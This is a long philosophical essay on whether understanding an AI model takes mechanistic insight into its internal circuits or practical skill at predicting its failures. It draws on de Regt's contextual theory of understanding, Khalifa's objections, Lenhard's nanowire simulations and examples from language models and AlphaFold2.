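# Whether understanding an AI model requires mechanistic insight or skilled practical competence

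## What it means to understand an AI model and to anticipate its failures

Most of today's AI systems, including the chatbots and coding assistants that run on language models, are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that a computer adjusts, example by example, until it does some task well. Its makers write the training procedure but not the resulting behaviour, so anyone who relies on the model faces the question of what it would take to understand it, which hardly arises for ordinary software. Machine learning researchers and philosophers of science have offered two main answers, one about the model's internal parts and one about what a person can do with the model. Much of the interest in the question comes from worry about failure. Fortune (2021) quoted Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, as saying that because researchers do not understand how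 these networks work, "it can be hard to reason about their errors".

Suppose two people work with the same small model that completes Python code. The analyst has a complete diagram of how the model selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string of text. The 12 components and 9 connections in the diagram are enough to do this almost perfectly. The user has never seen the diagram, but she has written code with the model for a year and usually knows when it will go wrong. When a long list contains other lists, she counts the closing brackets herself, though she could not say why the model makes mistakes there. Which of them understands the model?

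The user is invented, but the diagram is real. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues drew it at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small models with most connections forced to zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. The diagram shows a circuit, a set of connected components that researchers believe carries out one task. The evidence for this one is good. The models still did the tasks when the researchers froze everything outside the circuits, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuits. Still, the analyst's diagram covers only one of the model's many behaviors, while the user's feel for the model, though perhaps shallow, covers much of what it does.

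*Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares a similar pair, a novice driver and a mechanic. The novice knows a few separate rules, such as pulling over when the temperature gauge is in the red. The mechanic knows that the radiator cools the fluid that cools the engine, and that a faulty thermostat can block the flow, so she can work out which repair will help. She plainly understands more. But the comparison favors the mechanic a little, because the novice lacks practice as well as theory, while the user of the code model has a year of practice. Queloz and Beckmann also allow that a person's mental model of a domain can be tacit, consisting of settled expectations that she cannot put into words. By that definition, the user may understand the code model to some degree.

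Other philosophers would make a stronger claim for her. Robert Brandom equates understanding with practical mastery, and Philipp Koralus thinks competence is the part of understanding that matters. Queloz and Beckmann object that two people with the same record of success can still differ in how they would handle a case that is new to both.

### Weights, activations and opacity

A network takes in numbers and outputs numbers. With a language model, software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers. These pass through layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as changing any negative number to zero. With weights of 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2, while the inputs 1 and 4 give −2, which the rule changes to 0. The result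 is the neuron's activation, which neurons in the next layer take as an input. Other components, called attention heads, carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network finally outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

Training changes the weights a little at a time to raise the probability of the right token. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the activations differ for every input. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, writes the model as a function M<sub>θ</sub>: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs, Y is the set of outputs, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers.

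Anyone with the model's file can print every weight and record every activation. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that one could even write the model as a single complete and correct formula, but that the formula alone would not explain why the model behaved as it did in a given case. One obstacle is the quantity of numbers, and the other is that they are not sorted by meaning. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes ordinary networks in which each neuron connects to thousands of others and most neurons seem to serve many unrelated functions. A suspected cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

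This condition is usually called opacity. Boge adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Which elements are relevant depends on her purpose. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek have argued, as Boge reports, that extensive testing can justify trust in a model's outputs without looking inside it. Somebody who wants only that justification may lack nothing she needs, while the same model remains opaque to a colleague who wants to know how it arrives at its answers, even if he can read every number in it.

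### What the word "understanding" covers

The analyst and the user disagree about the model, whereas a scientist who trains a network to predict the shapes of proteins wants to understand proteins. Boge argues that understanding the phenomena is the ultimate aim in science, and that explaining the network is a means to it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the related point that accurate prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, so a network can be useful to scientists who cannot explain its results. This point is meant to cover physics experiments as much as biology.

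People can use a model to understand the world without understanding the model itself. Emily Sullivan has argued that this use is limited by missing evidence for the link between the model and the phenomenon, not by the model's internal complexity. If she is right, the scientist might learn something about proteins from a network without being able to follow its workings. Boge accepts this but expects the scientist to learn much less than an explanation would teach.

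Whether the model itself understands anything is a separate dispute. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that current systems often do, against sceptics who call language models "stochastic parrots". Resolving this dispute would not settle much of the disagreement between the analyst and the user. Engineers understand pocket calculators thoroughly, though hardly anyone thinks a calculator understands arithmetic. Someone could also credit a program with a deep understanding of chess without knowing how it picks its moves.

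The remaining sense, a person's understanding of the model, itself mixes several kinds of knowledge. The user knows *that* the model closes long nested lists incorrectly. This kind of knowledge can take little effort to acquire and doesn't require knowing the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding gives the example that one can know it is raining just by opening one's eyes, without knowing why. To know *why* the lists come out wrong, the user would need to know the cause. She also knows *how* to get working code out of the model, which the analyst may not know how to do, even with his diagram.

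Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that knowing how to do something is a distinct kind of knowledge, and that knowing facts, however many, is not enough for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and correctly tells her pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil now knows a fact about how to swim but still can't swim. Intellectualists reply that knowing how is knowledge of facts, but that a person must grasp those facts in a practical way, which the pupil does not yet do.

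If the intellectualists are right, the user's skill consists in knowing that certain ways of working with the model are ways to get good code. She could know all of this without knowing why any of them works, so the debate about know-how does not settle the question about the two people. The question stays open partly because of the grammar of "She understands the model." Philosophers distinguish understanding why something is so from "objectual" understanding, the grasp of a whole subject such as quantum physics. The sentence has the second form, and it is not obvious how much knowledge of why things work a person needs before it is true of her.

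### Three grades of anticipating failure

Failures offer a way to test both the analyst and the user, because whether an output is wrong does not depend on one's theory of understanding. But "she knows when it will fail" can mean several things.

Grade 1 is estimating how often a model fails on familiar cases. Someone checks 1,000 completions, finds 30 wrong, and expects about 3 per cent of the next batch to be wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 2 to 4 per cent. Making this estimate takes patience, but it doesn't require knowledge of the model's internal mechanisms or long experience of using it.

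People often want to know more than how often a method fails. Boge reports that attendees at a conference were asked whether they would choose a human surgeon with a 15 per cent risk of death or a robot with a 2 per cent risk whose workings nobody knows. All but one preferred the human, even though they had a full grade 1 answer. They may have been mistaken, and Boge suggests that the real use of explanations in medicine may be to win acceptance for the more reliable method.

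A plainer weakness of a failure rate is that it depends on the mix of cases used to measure it. Suppose the code model fails on 1 per cent of short lists and 40 per cent of long ones (invented figures). If 2 per cent of the lists in the check are long, the overall failure rate is about 1.8 per cent. If the same model is then used on a project where 30 per cent of the lists are long, the rate rises to nearly 13 per cent, even though the model's weights are unchanged. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which people trained or checked a model and the cases it now meets. The new cases are called out-of-distribution. A check with no long lists would have given no warning that the model often fails on them.

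Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scored much lower than reported on competition programming problems that were not in its training data. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk.

Grade 2 is the ability to flag a particular new case as likely to fail. Knowing that a model fails 3 per cent of the time does not show which cases will fail. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) represents this ability as a simple function m: x → {T, F} that records, for each input x, whether a person trusts the AI to get it right. People build up this function over many interactions, and never perfectly. A person who flags every case will catch every failure, but the flags are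 useless because they do not distinguish likely failures from likely successes.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the researchers built hidden faults into the AI players. One player stopped attacking whenever it had an odd number of marines and an enemy stood in the bottom left quarter of the map. Participants who understood this rule could predict the failure and prevent it by luring the enemy elsewhere, without knowing anything about weights. But the researchers had designed this fault to follow a simple rule, and the faults a network acquires in training may not be so simple.

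Grade 3 is predicting a kind of failure before anyone has seen it. Gao and colleagues also traced a circuit for counting brackets, which is relevant to the user's long lists. In this circuit, a signal marks each opening bracket, and an attention head averages that signal over all the text so far. The model uses this average to measure how deeply the lists are nested. With k opening brackets among n tokens, the average is roughly k/n, so it shrinks as a list gets longer, and at some length it should drop below the threshold for writing two closing brackets instead of one. The researchers inferred this from the circuit, then gave the full model longer lists and found that it did fail. Ordinary networks of similar ability, trained without the restriction on connections, failed in the same way.

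A person can meet a higher grade without meeting the lower ones. Someone with the bracket diagram could name the failure but have no idea how often programmers write lists that long, which belongs to grade 1. Grade 3, as defined, also doesn't require a diagram. The user would reach it by experience and analogy if she correctly guessed, from her trouble with lists, that the model would also lose count inside long nested function calls, and nobody had yet seen it do so.

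### The two standards

On the mechanistic standard, a person understands a model's behaviour if she knows which internal parts produce it and how they interact. Philosophers use "mechanism" for the parts whose organised activities together produce a phenomenon. On the standard of skilled practical competence, she understands a model if she can use it, or a theory of it, skilfully on new cases. The reference to theories comes from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who uses "intelligibility" for the qualities of a theory that let given scientists in a given context use it skilfully.

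By the mechanistic standard, the analyst understands how the model closes strings, and the user does not understand even that. The user has the better claim by the practical standard, at least if her feel for the model carries over to code unlike the code she has been writing. The mechanistic standard is also stricter than it may look, because it requires understanding how the model's parts interact as well as the parts themselves. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that better tools for looking inside models have widened the gap between "seeing a feature and understanding the computation" and made it harder to notice.

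One can hold that understanding a model requires both mechanistic insight and practical competence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think so. Mechanistic interpretability explains trained networks by finding the internal parts and interactions that cause their behaviour, and the paper argues that it is a mistake to set mechanism against behaviour. Researchers learn what a part does by seeing what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole, and odd failures in edge cases are often the best clue to which algorithm the network is using. On this view, researchers who study a model's mechanisms would benefit from talking to the people who use it.

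One could also reject both views. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) anticipates a general theory of training, "learning mechanics", that would explain why networks form the mechanisms they do. The paper presents this theory as an aid to mechanistic interpretability, not a rival. But someone who thought that understanding a network consists in knowing such laws would conclude that neither the analyst nor the user understands it.

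## De Regt's contextual theory: understanding as skilled use of a theory

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science treated understanding as a matter for psychology. Carl Hempel, whose model of explanation dominated the field, treated an explanation as an argument that derives an event from laws of nature and the conditions in which it happened. It did not matter to him whether anyone found the argument enlightening. In 1965 he wrote that words like "comprehensible" have no place in the vocabulary of logic, because they concern "the psychological or pragmatic aspects of explanation". De Jong and De Haro point out in *Technological Understanding* (2025) that Hempel can also be read more mildly, as holding that "explanation is understanding enough".

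Hempel had some reason for his suspicion, because feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. The philosopher J. D. Trout distinguishes genuine understanding from counterfeit understanding. Someone who has watched a good video about neural networks may feel satisfied that they understand them and still be unable to work out anything new about any network.

Henk de Regt agrees that the feeling of understanding proves little and leaves it out of his theory. He distinguishes it from understanding a theory, which is being able to use it, and understanding a phenomenon, which is having an adequate explanation of it. He argues against Hempel that scientists cannot have such an explanation without being able to use a theory. Constructing an explanation from a theory involves choosing what to include and what to ignore, which takes skill as well as knowledge of the theory's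 laws. Trout objected that an account built on scientists' skills obscures what an explanation is.

### The two criteria

De Regt and the physicist and philosopher Dennis Dieks published the theory in 2005, and de Regt developed it most fully in a 2017 book. The theory consists of two linked criteria.

According to the Criterion for Understanding Phenomena, scientists understand a phenomenon P if and only if there is an explanation of P that is "based on an ..." and conforms to the basic values of empirical adequacy (fit with the observations) and internal consistency.

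Under the Criterion for the Intelligibility of Theories, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a context C if they can "recognise qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

The first criterion uses "if and only if", but the second uses only "if", so a theory might be intelligible without meeting the second. De Regt defines intelligibility more broadly, as the value scientists place on whatever qualities of a theory help them use it, and no single quality is required. *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, Lawler's review of the 2017 book, lists visualizability, appeal to causes and unification as the main qualities, and simplicity and continuity among the others.

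A gas in a closed, rigid container is the standard example. According to the kinetic theory, the gas consists of molecules moving in all directions, and their collisions with the walls produce its pressure. Heating the gas makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must go up.

Anyone who follows this has recognised a consequence of the theory without calculating anything. UCF Pressbooks' *Temperature, Kinetic Theory, and the Gas Laws* gives the exact relation as PV = ⅓Nmv², where P is the pressure, V the volume, N the number of molecules, m the mass of each, and v² the average of their squared speeds. PV also equals NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant, so heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin at fixed volume raises the pressure by 10 per cent. The informal reasoning gives only the direction of this change, but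 it also helps explain why the speed is squared. Molecules that move about 5 per cent faster hit the walls about 5 per cent more often and about 5 per cent harder, which together raise the pressure by roughly 10 per cent.

The skill shows when the case changes. Visionlearning's *Physical States and Properties* describes how Daniel Bernoulli, reasoning this way in the eighteenth century, imagined a cylinder with a movable piston. When the air inside is heated, the particles strike the piston more often and push it higher. A student who had memorised "heat raises pressure" would get this case wrong, because a freely moving piston lets the gas expand until its pressure again balances the weight above. A student who can use the theory sees that the volume grows instead. This is a what-if inference, a conclusion about what the system would do under different conditions.

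### Why the standard depends on context

In Newton's theory of gravitation, every body attracts every other across empty space. Many of his contemporaries found this unintelligible because they believed that bodies could act on each other only by contact. Christiaan Huygens preferred to explain weight by a swirl of fine matter that pushes bodies towards the Earth. Newton himself warned readers, in a passage that *The Concept of Causation* quotes, not to suppose that in speaking of attraction he was "defining a species or mode of action of a physical cause". During the eighteenth century physicists got used to attraction at a distance, and many came to regard it as a model for explaining other phenomena. In the nineteenth century, field theories made it suspect again.

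De Regt concludes that intelligibility is a relation between a theory and the people who use it. Newton's law had not changed much in the meantime, but physicists' background beliefs and skills had. He draws the same lesson from later physics. Lord Kelvin's test of understanding a subject was whether one could make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted theories that one could visualise. After quantum theory, Kelvin's test no longer worked as a general rule. Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands quantum mechanics, which Höhl quotes in *Scientific Understanding* (2024), may have meant only that nobody can picture it. By de Regt's criterion, the theory is still intelligible to physicists who can tell roughly what an atom will do before they solve the equations.

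Huygens fits this account less well than he seems to, because he met the second criterion as written and still rejected attraction as an explanation. He could follow Newton's mathematics, see what the law implied for the planets, and accept much of the astronomy. It seems that a person can reason well with a theory she does not believe. If so, the criterion measures her skill with the theory, but not whether she finds it a satisfying account of how things are.

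De Regt responds to the worry that anything could count as understanding if the standard varies with a theory's users. The criterion stays the same, although context determines which theories meet it. He also applies it mainly to scientific communities, so one person's conviction that a theory makes sense carries little weight. And an explanation must still fit the observations and be internally consistent.

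Kareem Khalifa, reviewing *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), doubts that this is enough. A just-so story, made up afterwards to fit the facts, can be intelligible, consistent and adequate to the data. For example, when an AI model botches a task, people sometimes say that it "got confused", an explanation that would fit any failure but that no one could have used to predict one.

De Regt excludes intelligent design because its principles cannot be used to build specific, empirically adequate explanations of particular phenomena. Stories like "it got confused" fail for the same reason. But Khalifa points out that de Regt is more lenient with psychology and sociology, where he accepts "loosely circumscribed theoretical principles", so it is not obvious which theories his criterion excludes.

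Khalifa also reports that de Regt accepts, in some contexts, that the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it. This would be a problem for an engineer. One can infer the pole's height from its shadow but cannot shorten the pole by shortening the shadow, and a person who wants to repair a model needs to know which of two correlated things would change the other.

### What plays the part of the theory for an AI model

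To apply the criteria to a trained model, we can treat its behaviour as the phenomenon. We then need a theory, and there are several candidates.

The weights are the most complete description, because together with the rules for combining them, they determine every output. But to derive an output from them, a person must do all the multiplications and additions, which amounts to running the model. Under De Regt's criterion, she must be able to do without this exact calculation. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, make a similar point about AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. They call it an oracle, which gives answers but does not directly give scientists new understanding.

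A circuit account can do better if it is small enough. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is intelligible to anyone who knows how averages behave, because they can predict, without computing any activations, that it fails on long lists. An accurate diagram of 50,000 components would not be intelligible to the same person if they needed a computer to work out its consequences.

The remaining candidate is a set of general facts about how people train such models and what input the models receive. These facts don't describe the parts of any particular network, but they can support surprisingly specific conclusions. The best-known example in the early 2020s was spelling. Chatbots that wrote fluent essays miscounted the letters in ordinary words, and in 2024 people often joked that several of them counted only two r's in "strawberry".

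A person who knew about tokens could have inferred trouble of this kind without running any model. Language models receive text as tokens rather than letters, so "strawberry" might reach the network as one token or as pieces such as "straw" and "berry". The numbers that represent a token do not show its letters as print does, so the model can get the letters of "berry" right only if it learned them in training, for example from texts that spell the word out. Such texts are rare compared with texts that merely use the word, and rarer still for unusual words. Tasks that depend on letters, such as counting them, reversing them or solving anagrams, should therefore be harder for the model than its command of meaning would suggest.

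The same facts also support what-if inferences. If the user types the word with hyphens between the letters, most letters will probably become separate tokens, and the model should miscount less often. If it doesn't, counting itself may be the real difficulty, and the token explanation is at best incomplete. A model that read text one character at a time should not have this problem, though it might have others.

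This reasoning reaches grade 3, since someone could use it to predict a kind of failure before anyone had seen it. It helps little with grade 1, because nobody could have derived from the facts about tokens how often a given chatbot would miscount letters, or whether it would count those in "banana" correctly. The prediction also held only while other things stayed equal. Many later chatbots still process text as tokens but avoid the problem by writing a word out letter by letter before counting, or by running a line of code.

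It is debatable whether a few facts about tokens count as a theory, but they are no looser than the principles that de Regt accepts in psychology. *Understanding Physics* (2021) argues that philosophers of explanation focus on why-questions and have mostly overlooked what-questions, such as "What is a gas?" The facts about tokens begin by answering a what-question, "What does the model take in?", and that answer provides much of the explanation in the spelling case.

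### Explanation as well as skill

A second person might never have heard of tokens but chat with these systems every day and have noticed that they cannot spell. She would predict the next miscount as confidently as the first person. On de Regt's theory, she would not understand why it happened, because she would have no explanation of it.

It is easy to miss this, given how much de Regt says about skill. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, discuss his view under the heading "Understanding beyond explanation", as one of several accounts that do not tie understanding to explaining. Lawler reads him the other way. As she puts his view, there can be explanations that give no understanding, because the theory behind them is unintelligible, but there is no understanding why without an explanation. The first criterion plainly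 supports her, since it makes an explanation a necessary condition. (De Regt's notion of explanation is admittedly generous. He counts arguments of many kinds, causal or not.)

One of his earlier statements is slightly closer to the view of Lawrence and colleagues. In the abstract of *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to generate predictions of a system's behaviour, and doesn't mention explaining it. But even this weaker version requires a theory, which the person who has only noticed the spelling mistakes doesn't have.

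She might claim that her generalisation, "Chatbots do badly when letters matter", is a theory of sorts, since she can recognise its consequences without calculating. Lawler argues that the second criterion does commit de Regt to saying that citing a correlation can provide understanding, and counts this against him. It would be strange if the person who knew about tokens and the person who knew only the correlation were judged to understand equally well, when only the first could say what effect hyphens would have.

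The theory therefore does not directly support the idea that competence without explanation is enough for understanding. Philosophers who want to relax the demand for an explanation, such as Johannes Lenhard and Andrés Páez, have to depart from de Regt. But his theory does not refute them either, because it concerns understanding why and, as Lawler notes, he does not deal with understanding how or with objectual understanding. The code model's user could fail his test for understanding why the model made each of its mistakes and still have some claim to understand the model as a whole.

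His demand for skill counts against some people who know a great deal about mechanisms. An analyst who has a diagram but cannot say what would happen if a string were longer or one connection were missing has an explanation on paper but no intelligible theory behind it.

### Whether the skill is just more knowledge

Khalifa has pressed a different objection for more than a decade. He suspects that talk of skill adds nothing to what philosophers already say about knowing explanations. His general challenge, in *EMU Defended*, is that ideas about how people come to know scientific explanations can capture "without loss" any philosophically relevant idea about scientific understanding. Elsewhere he says that understanding amounts to knowing that the explaining statement and the thing to be explained are both true, and knowing the correct explanatory link between them. Michael Strevens holds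 a related view, that a person understands a phenomenon if and only if she grasps a correct explanation of it.

For the miscounted r's, Khalifa's three items are that the model reads tokens, that it miscounted, and that the first explains the second because tokens do not display their letters. It is hard to see what else understanding the error would require. Khalifa allows that a person may well need reasoning skills to acquire this knowledge, but he holds that having it is enough for understanding.

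De Regt took up the challenge in *Can scientific understanding be reduced to knowledge?* (2022, dated 2023 in some records), a chapter in a volume Khalifa co-edited. The core of his position was already in the 2015 paper, where he identified understanding with a skill "rather than with knowledge". He and Dieks had earlier called this skill an extra cognitive ingredient, which a person needs in addition to knowing the theory before she can use it. For example, a student who can recite all three items about the r's knows an explanation, but she lacks the skill to produce the next one if she has no idea whether the same model will have trouble sorting names by their last letter.

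Khalifa could reply that she lacks a further piece of knowledge, about sorting. This reply works for any single case, but there are endlessly many cases, and the skilled person did not memorise them one by one. A defender of Khalifa might then side with the intellectualists about know-how and count the skill itself as knowledge. The two sides would then seem to disagree mostly about what to call the ability.

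Khalifa's account looks adequate for explaining a known failure, but it explains less about the person who foresees one. His second item is knowledge that the thing to be explained is true. Before anyone has seen the model miscount, nobody can know by observation that it does. A person could infer it from the facts about tokens, but she would then be relying on the ability that de Regt describes.

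The other disagreement is over factivity, the requirement that understanding rest on truths. Khalifa's first item includes this requirement. De Regt rejects it because scientists make good use of theories they know are partly false. The simplest form of the kinetic theory, for example, treats molecules as tiny hard balls. People who work with language models also rely on rough pictures, such as the idea that a chatbot continues a text in the most plausible way. De Regt can allow such a picture as long as it supports explanations that fit the evidence. But a false picture may work well on familiar cases and mislead on new ones, and its users may have no warning when it does.

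More recently the two sides have moved closer. Khalifa (2023), in *Should Friends and Frenemies of Understanding be Friends?*, uses the early history of the standard model of particle physics to argue for combining the two accounts. He thinks de Regt's account better describes how scientists come to consider an explanation, and his own better describes how they compare it with its rivals. He considers their disagreement over factivity more apparent than real, and argues that it disappears if one takes a "voluntaristic" approach to scientific realism, which roughly means allowing reasonable people to differ over how far to believe a successful theory.

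### Turning the criteria into tests

Krenn and colleagues adopted de Regt and Dieks's theory because it lets them check whether scientists have understood an idea by looking at what they can do with it, without having to inspect their methods. In their view, a computer search that found the best battery material yet would not give chemists understanding if they could not use the underlying principle elsewhere without more computation. Simulations of ammonia under high pressure did produce understanding by the same test. Researchers expected a dense phase of ordinary NH₃ but found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, familiar from acid-base chemistry, and scientists can now apply the principle to matter at high pressure without running a simulation.

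De Regt, Kristian Barman and others have proposed a more formal test, a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines. According to the notes to an interview with De Regt on the podcast Brain Inspired, one test might serve for both because his kind of understanding requires neither subjective awareness nor truth, so a tester can look at performance alone. De Jong and De Haro list the skills involved, which include making explanatory connections, giving clarifying examples and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

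A similar test could show whether a person understands an AI model. She would be given the facts about tokens and a list of tasks, and asked to predict, without running the model, which tasks it will do badly and why. The list should include tasks that look hard given those facts, such as sorting words by their last letter, and tasks that don't, such as translating a sentence. Otherwise she could do well by flagging everything. The tasks should also be new to her, because many people have heard about "strawberry" and would pass that item from memory.

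Lawler's criticisms limit what the results would mean. The second criterion states only a sufficient condition, so a person who fails to meet it might still find the theory intelligible. Lawler thinks recognising consequences is better seen as a sign of intelligibility than as a condition for it. She also notes that de Regt says understanding comes in degrees, but neither criterion allows for degrees. A benchmark needs them because it produces scores. One could count the consequences a person recognises, but a higher count might reflect quicker thinking rather than a richer explanation. Lawler finds it more natural to measure understanding by the explanation's content.

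### Understanding an artefact

De Regt designed his theory for natural phenomena, but an AI model is also a product that people build and use. De Jong and De Haro extend the theory to technology by treating an artefact as the counterpart of a theory. An engineer or user employs an artefact to achieve something, as a scientist uses a theory to explain something. They define technological understanding as the ability to recognise how a practical aim can be achieved by using an artefact. The person must find the artefact intelligible, much as a scientist must find a theory intelligible, and must have some feel for what the artefact will do in different circumstances.

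"Use" here includes thinking up applications as well as pressing buttons. Designers need the more specific ability to devise an artefact whose physical structure produces a phenomenon that serves the aim. One of the paper's examples is magnetic resonance imaging. A scanner's designers must know which physical effect will yield an image and how to arrange magnets and coils to produce it. A radiographer presumably needs less of this knowledge and a better sense of which scan will answer a doctor's question.

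The designer's half of this account fits neural networks badly. Unlike the makers of a scanner, who choose the structure that makes it work, the makers of a language model choose an architecture, the data and a training procedure. Training then produces most of the structure that matters for a given behaviour, so the makers may be unable to explain, for example, how the model closes a bracket.

The code model's user has a stronger claim to understanding under this definition than under de Regt's own, because she recognises how to get working code out of the model and anticipates where it will fail. But De Jong and De Haro describe understanding as the ability to apply knowledge, including causal knowledge, so her skill might not qualify if it isn't based on knowledge.

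## Practical competence without an explanation

Some philosophers think a person can understand a system through what she can do with it, even if she cannot explain how it works. They would not require the user of the code model to base her skill on knowledge of causes. But they have different skills in mind. Johannes Lenhard writes about scientists who build computer simulations, and Phillip Hintikka Kieval and Oscar Westerblad write about those who build neural networks. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski focus on whether a person can predict what a system would do, and Andrés Páez on whether she can use it. A person can have one of these skills without another. An engineer may know how to train a good translation model without knowing which sentences it will get wrong, while a translator who corrects its output all day may know that very well but be unable to train a model.

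### Building: the gold nanowire

In 1990 Uzi Landman, a materials scientist, and his colleagues simulated what happens when a nickel tip comes close to a sheet of gold. Gold atoms jumped across to the tip. When the researchers pulled the tip away, it drew out a gold wire on the scale of a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre. This amazed Landman, who said that "gold is not supposed to do this". Experimenters confirmed the prediction some years later with atomic force microscopes.

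Lenhard (2005), in *Surprised by a Nanowire*, asks what Landman had understood. Landman knew the laws that govern atoms, because his team had written them into the program. But nobody had worked out from those laws that a wire would form, since the equations for so many interacting particles are too hard to solve directly, a difficulty Lenhard calls the complexity barrier. Landman got around the barrier by running the program, which showed him that the wire would form. But even the people who had built the simulation still could not follow how the laws produced the wire.

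Landman did gain control. In a later study, he simulated two surfaces sliding past each other with a thin film of lubricant between them. The long lubricant molecules lined up in layers, and friction rose. When he made the gap between the surfaces oscillate slightly, the layers broke up and friction fell. He could search for good conditions by changing the settings and watching what happened, much as the code model's user learned where her model goes wrong. Lenhard calls this pragmatic understanding, which aims at "stable design rules" for building reliable devices.

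De Regt counts a theory as intelligible if a person can see roughly what follows from it without calculating. Lenhard describes scientists who get a feel for a model by having a computer repeat the calculations as often as they like. He agrees with de Regt that knowing a theory is not enough for understanding, but he doesn't require anyone to find the theory intelligible.

Lenhard thinks theoretical explanations are better than practical competence where scientists can get them, but he doubts that they can in much of nanoscience. He also admits that his account does not explain why anyone should trust a simulation that nobody can follow. Scientists accept a simulation as a whole, after adjusting its parameters together until its behaviour looks right. An error in one part could therefore cancel an error in another and stay hidden until conditions change. In medicine, clinical trials check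 the results of animal experiments, and aircraft makers still test prototypes. The gold wire counted as a success for simulation only after someone had made a real one.

### Building: the triangles in AlphaFold2

In *Deep Learning as Method-Learning*, Kieval and Westerblad (2024) extend Lenhard's idea to neural networks. They argue that people who build successful networks follow design rules, learned from what worked before, that make the networks reliable. This is their reply to the suspicion that neural networks are kludges, which work up to a point that nobody can specify. They claim that knowing the design rules is a form of understanding that neither depends on explanation nor reduces to it.

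Many of the rules concern inductive bias, any preference for learning some patterns over others. A network needs such a bias because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples but give different outputs for new ones.

Kieval and Westerblad take their main case from AlphaFold2, with which Google DeepMind won a leading protein-prediction contest. As it predicts a protein's shape, the network fills in a table with an entry for each pair of amino acids in the chain, summarising how far apart they are. These distances must satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, if A is 5 units from B, and B is 4 units from C, then A and C can be at most 9 units apart. A network that estimated each distance separately might put A and C 12 units apart, which is geometrically impossible.

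DeepMind's researchers addressed this with a step that they named triangle attention. Suppose the network is revising its entry for the pair i and j. It takes the entries that pair i with every other amino acid k, scores the relevance of each, and mixes their contents into the entry for i and j according to the scores. So far this uses only two sides of the triangle with corners i, j and k. The side between j and k comes in through an extra number, b<sub>jk</sub>:

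score for k = match between ij and ik + b<sub>jk</sub>

An exponential function then turns the scores into shares. For example, if two candidates for k match equally well, but one has b = 2 and the other has b = 0 (invented numbers), the first gets a share of e²/(e² + 1), or about 88 per cent, and the second gets about 12 per cent. Without b, each would get 50 per cent.

Kieval and Westerblad say this forces the distances to obey the triangle inequality, but "pushes" would be a safer word. As they describe it, the step only makes information about the missing side available at the right moment, without checking distances or rejecting impossible ones. The network still has to learn from examples how to use that information.

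The designers could not have said why the trained network gave a particular protein a particular shape, but they could say why the missing side belonged in the score. The distances have to describe a real object, and distances in real objects obey the triangle inequality. This explanation of the design also supports what-if inferences. If the engineers removed b<sub>jk</sub>, impossible triangles should become more common. If they wanted to predict air fares between pairs of cities, they would not have this reason to copy the step, because a direct flight can cost more than two connecting ones.

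Kieval and Westerblad's claim fits unexplained rules better than it fits this one. They mention 2017 experiments that led Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues to argue that traditional statistical theory could not explain why very large networks do so well on new examples. Engineers kept building such networks anyway. Kieval and Westerblad quote the philosopher John Dewey on this stage of inquiry, when people see that an action and its result are connected but "do not see how they are". An unexplained rule may be very reliable, but someone who knows the reason for a rule can often tell when that reason no longer applies, without having to wait for the rule to fail.

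A builder's knowledge can also help her anticipate failures. AlphaFold2 uses a set of related protein sequences, in which some positions tend to change together. If a positively charged amino acid has turned negative in some relatives, and a negatively charged one far along the chain has turned positive in the same relatives, the two probably sit close together in the folded protein. Someone who knows this could expect AlphaFold2 to be less accurate on a protein with few known relatives, without looking at the network's weights. That would be a grade 3 prediction, of a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen. The prediction would still depend on an explanation, but of the method rather than the trained network's parts.

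### Predicting: the what-if account

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences. A person understands a phenomenon to the extent that she can tell what would have happened if things had been different and how to bring about a change she wants. The more of these questions she can answer, and the more precisely, the more she understands. They add that some questions matter more than others, so answering many trivial ones does not show much understanding.

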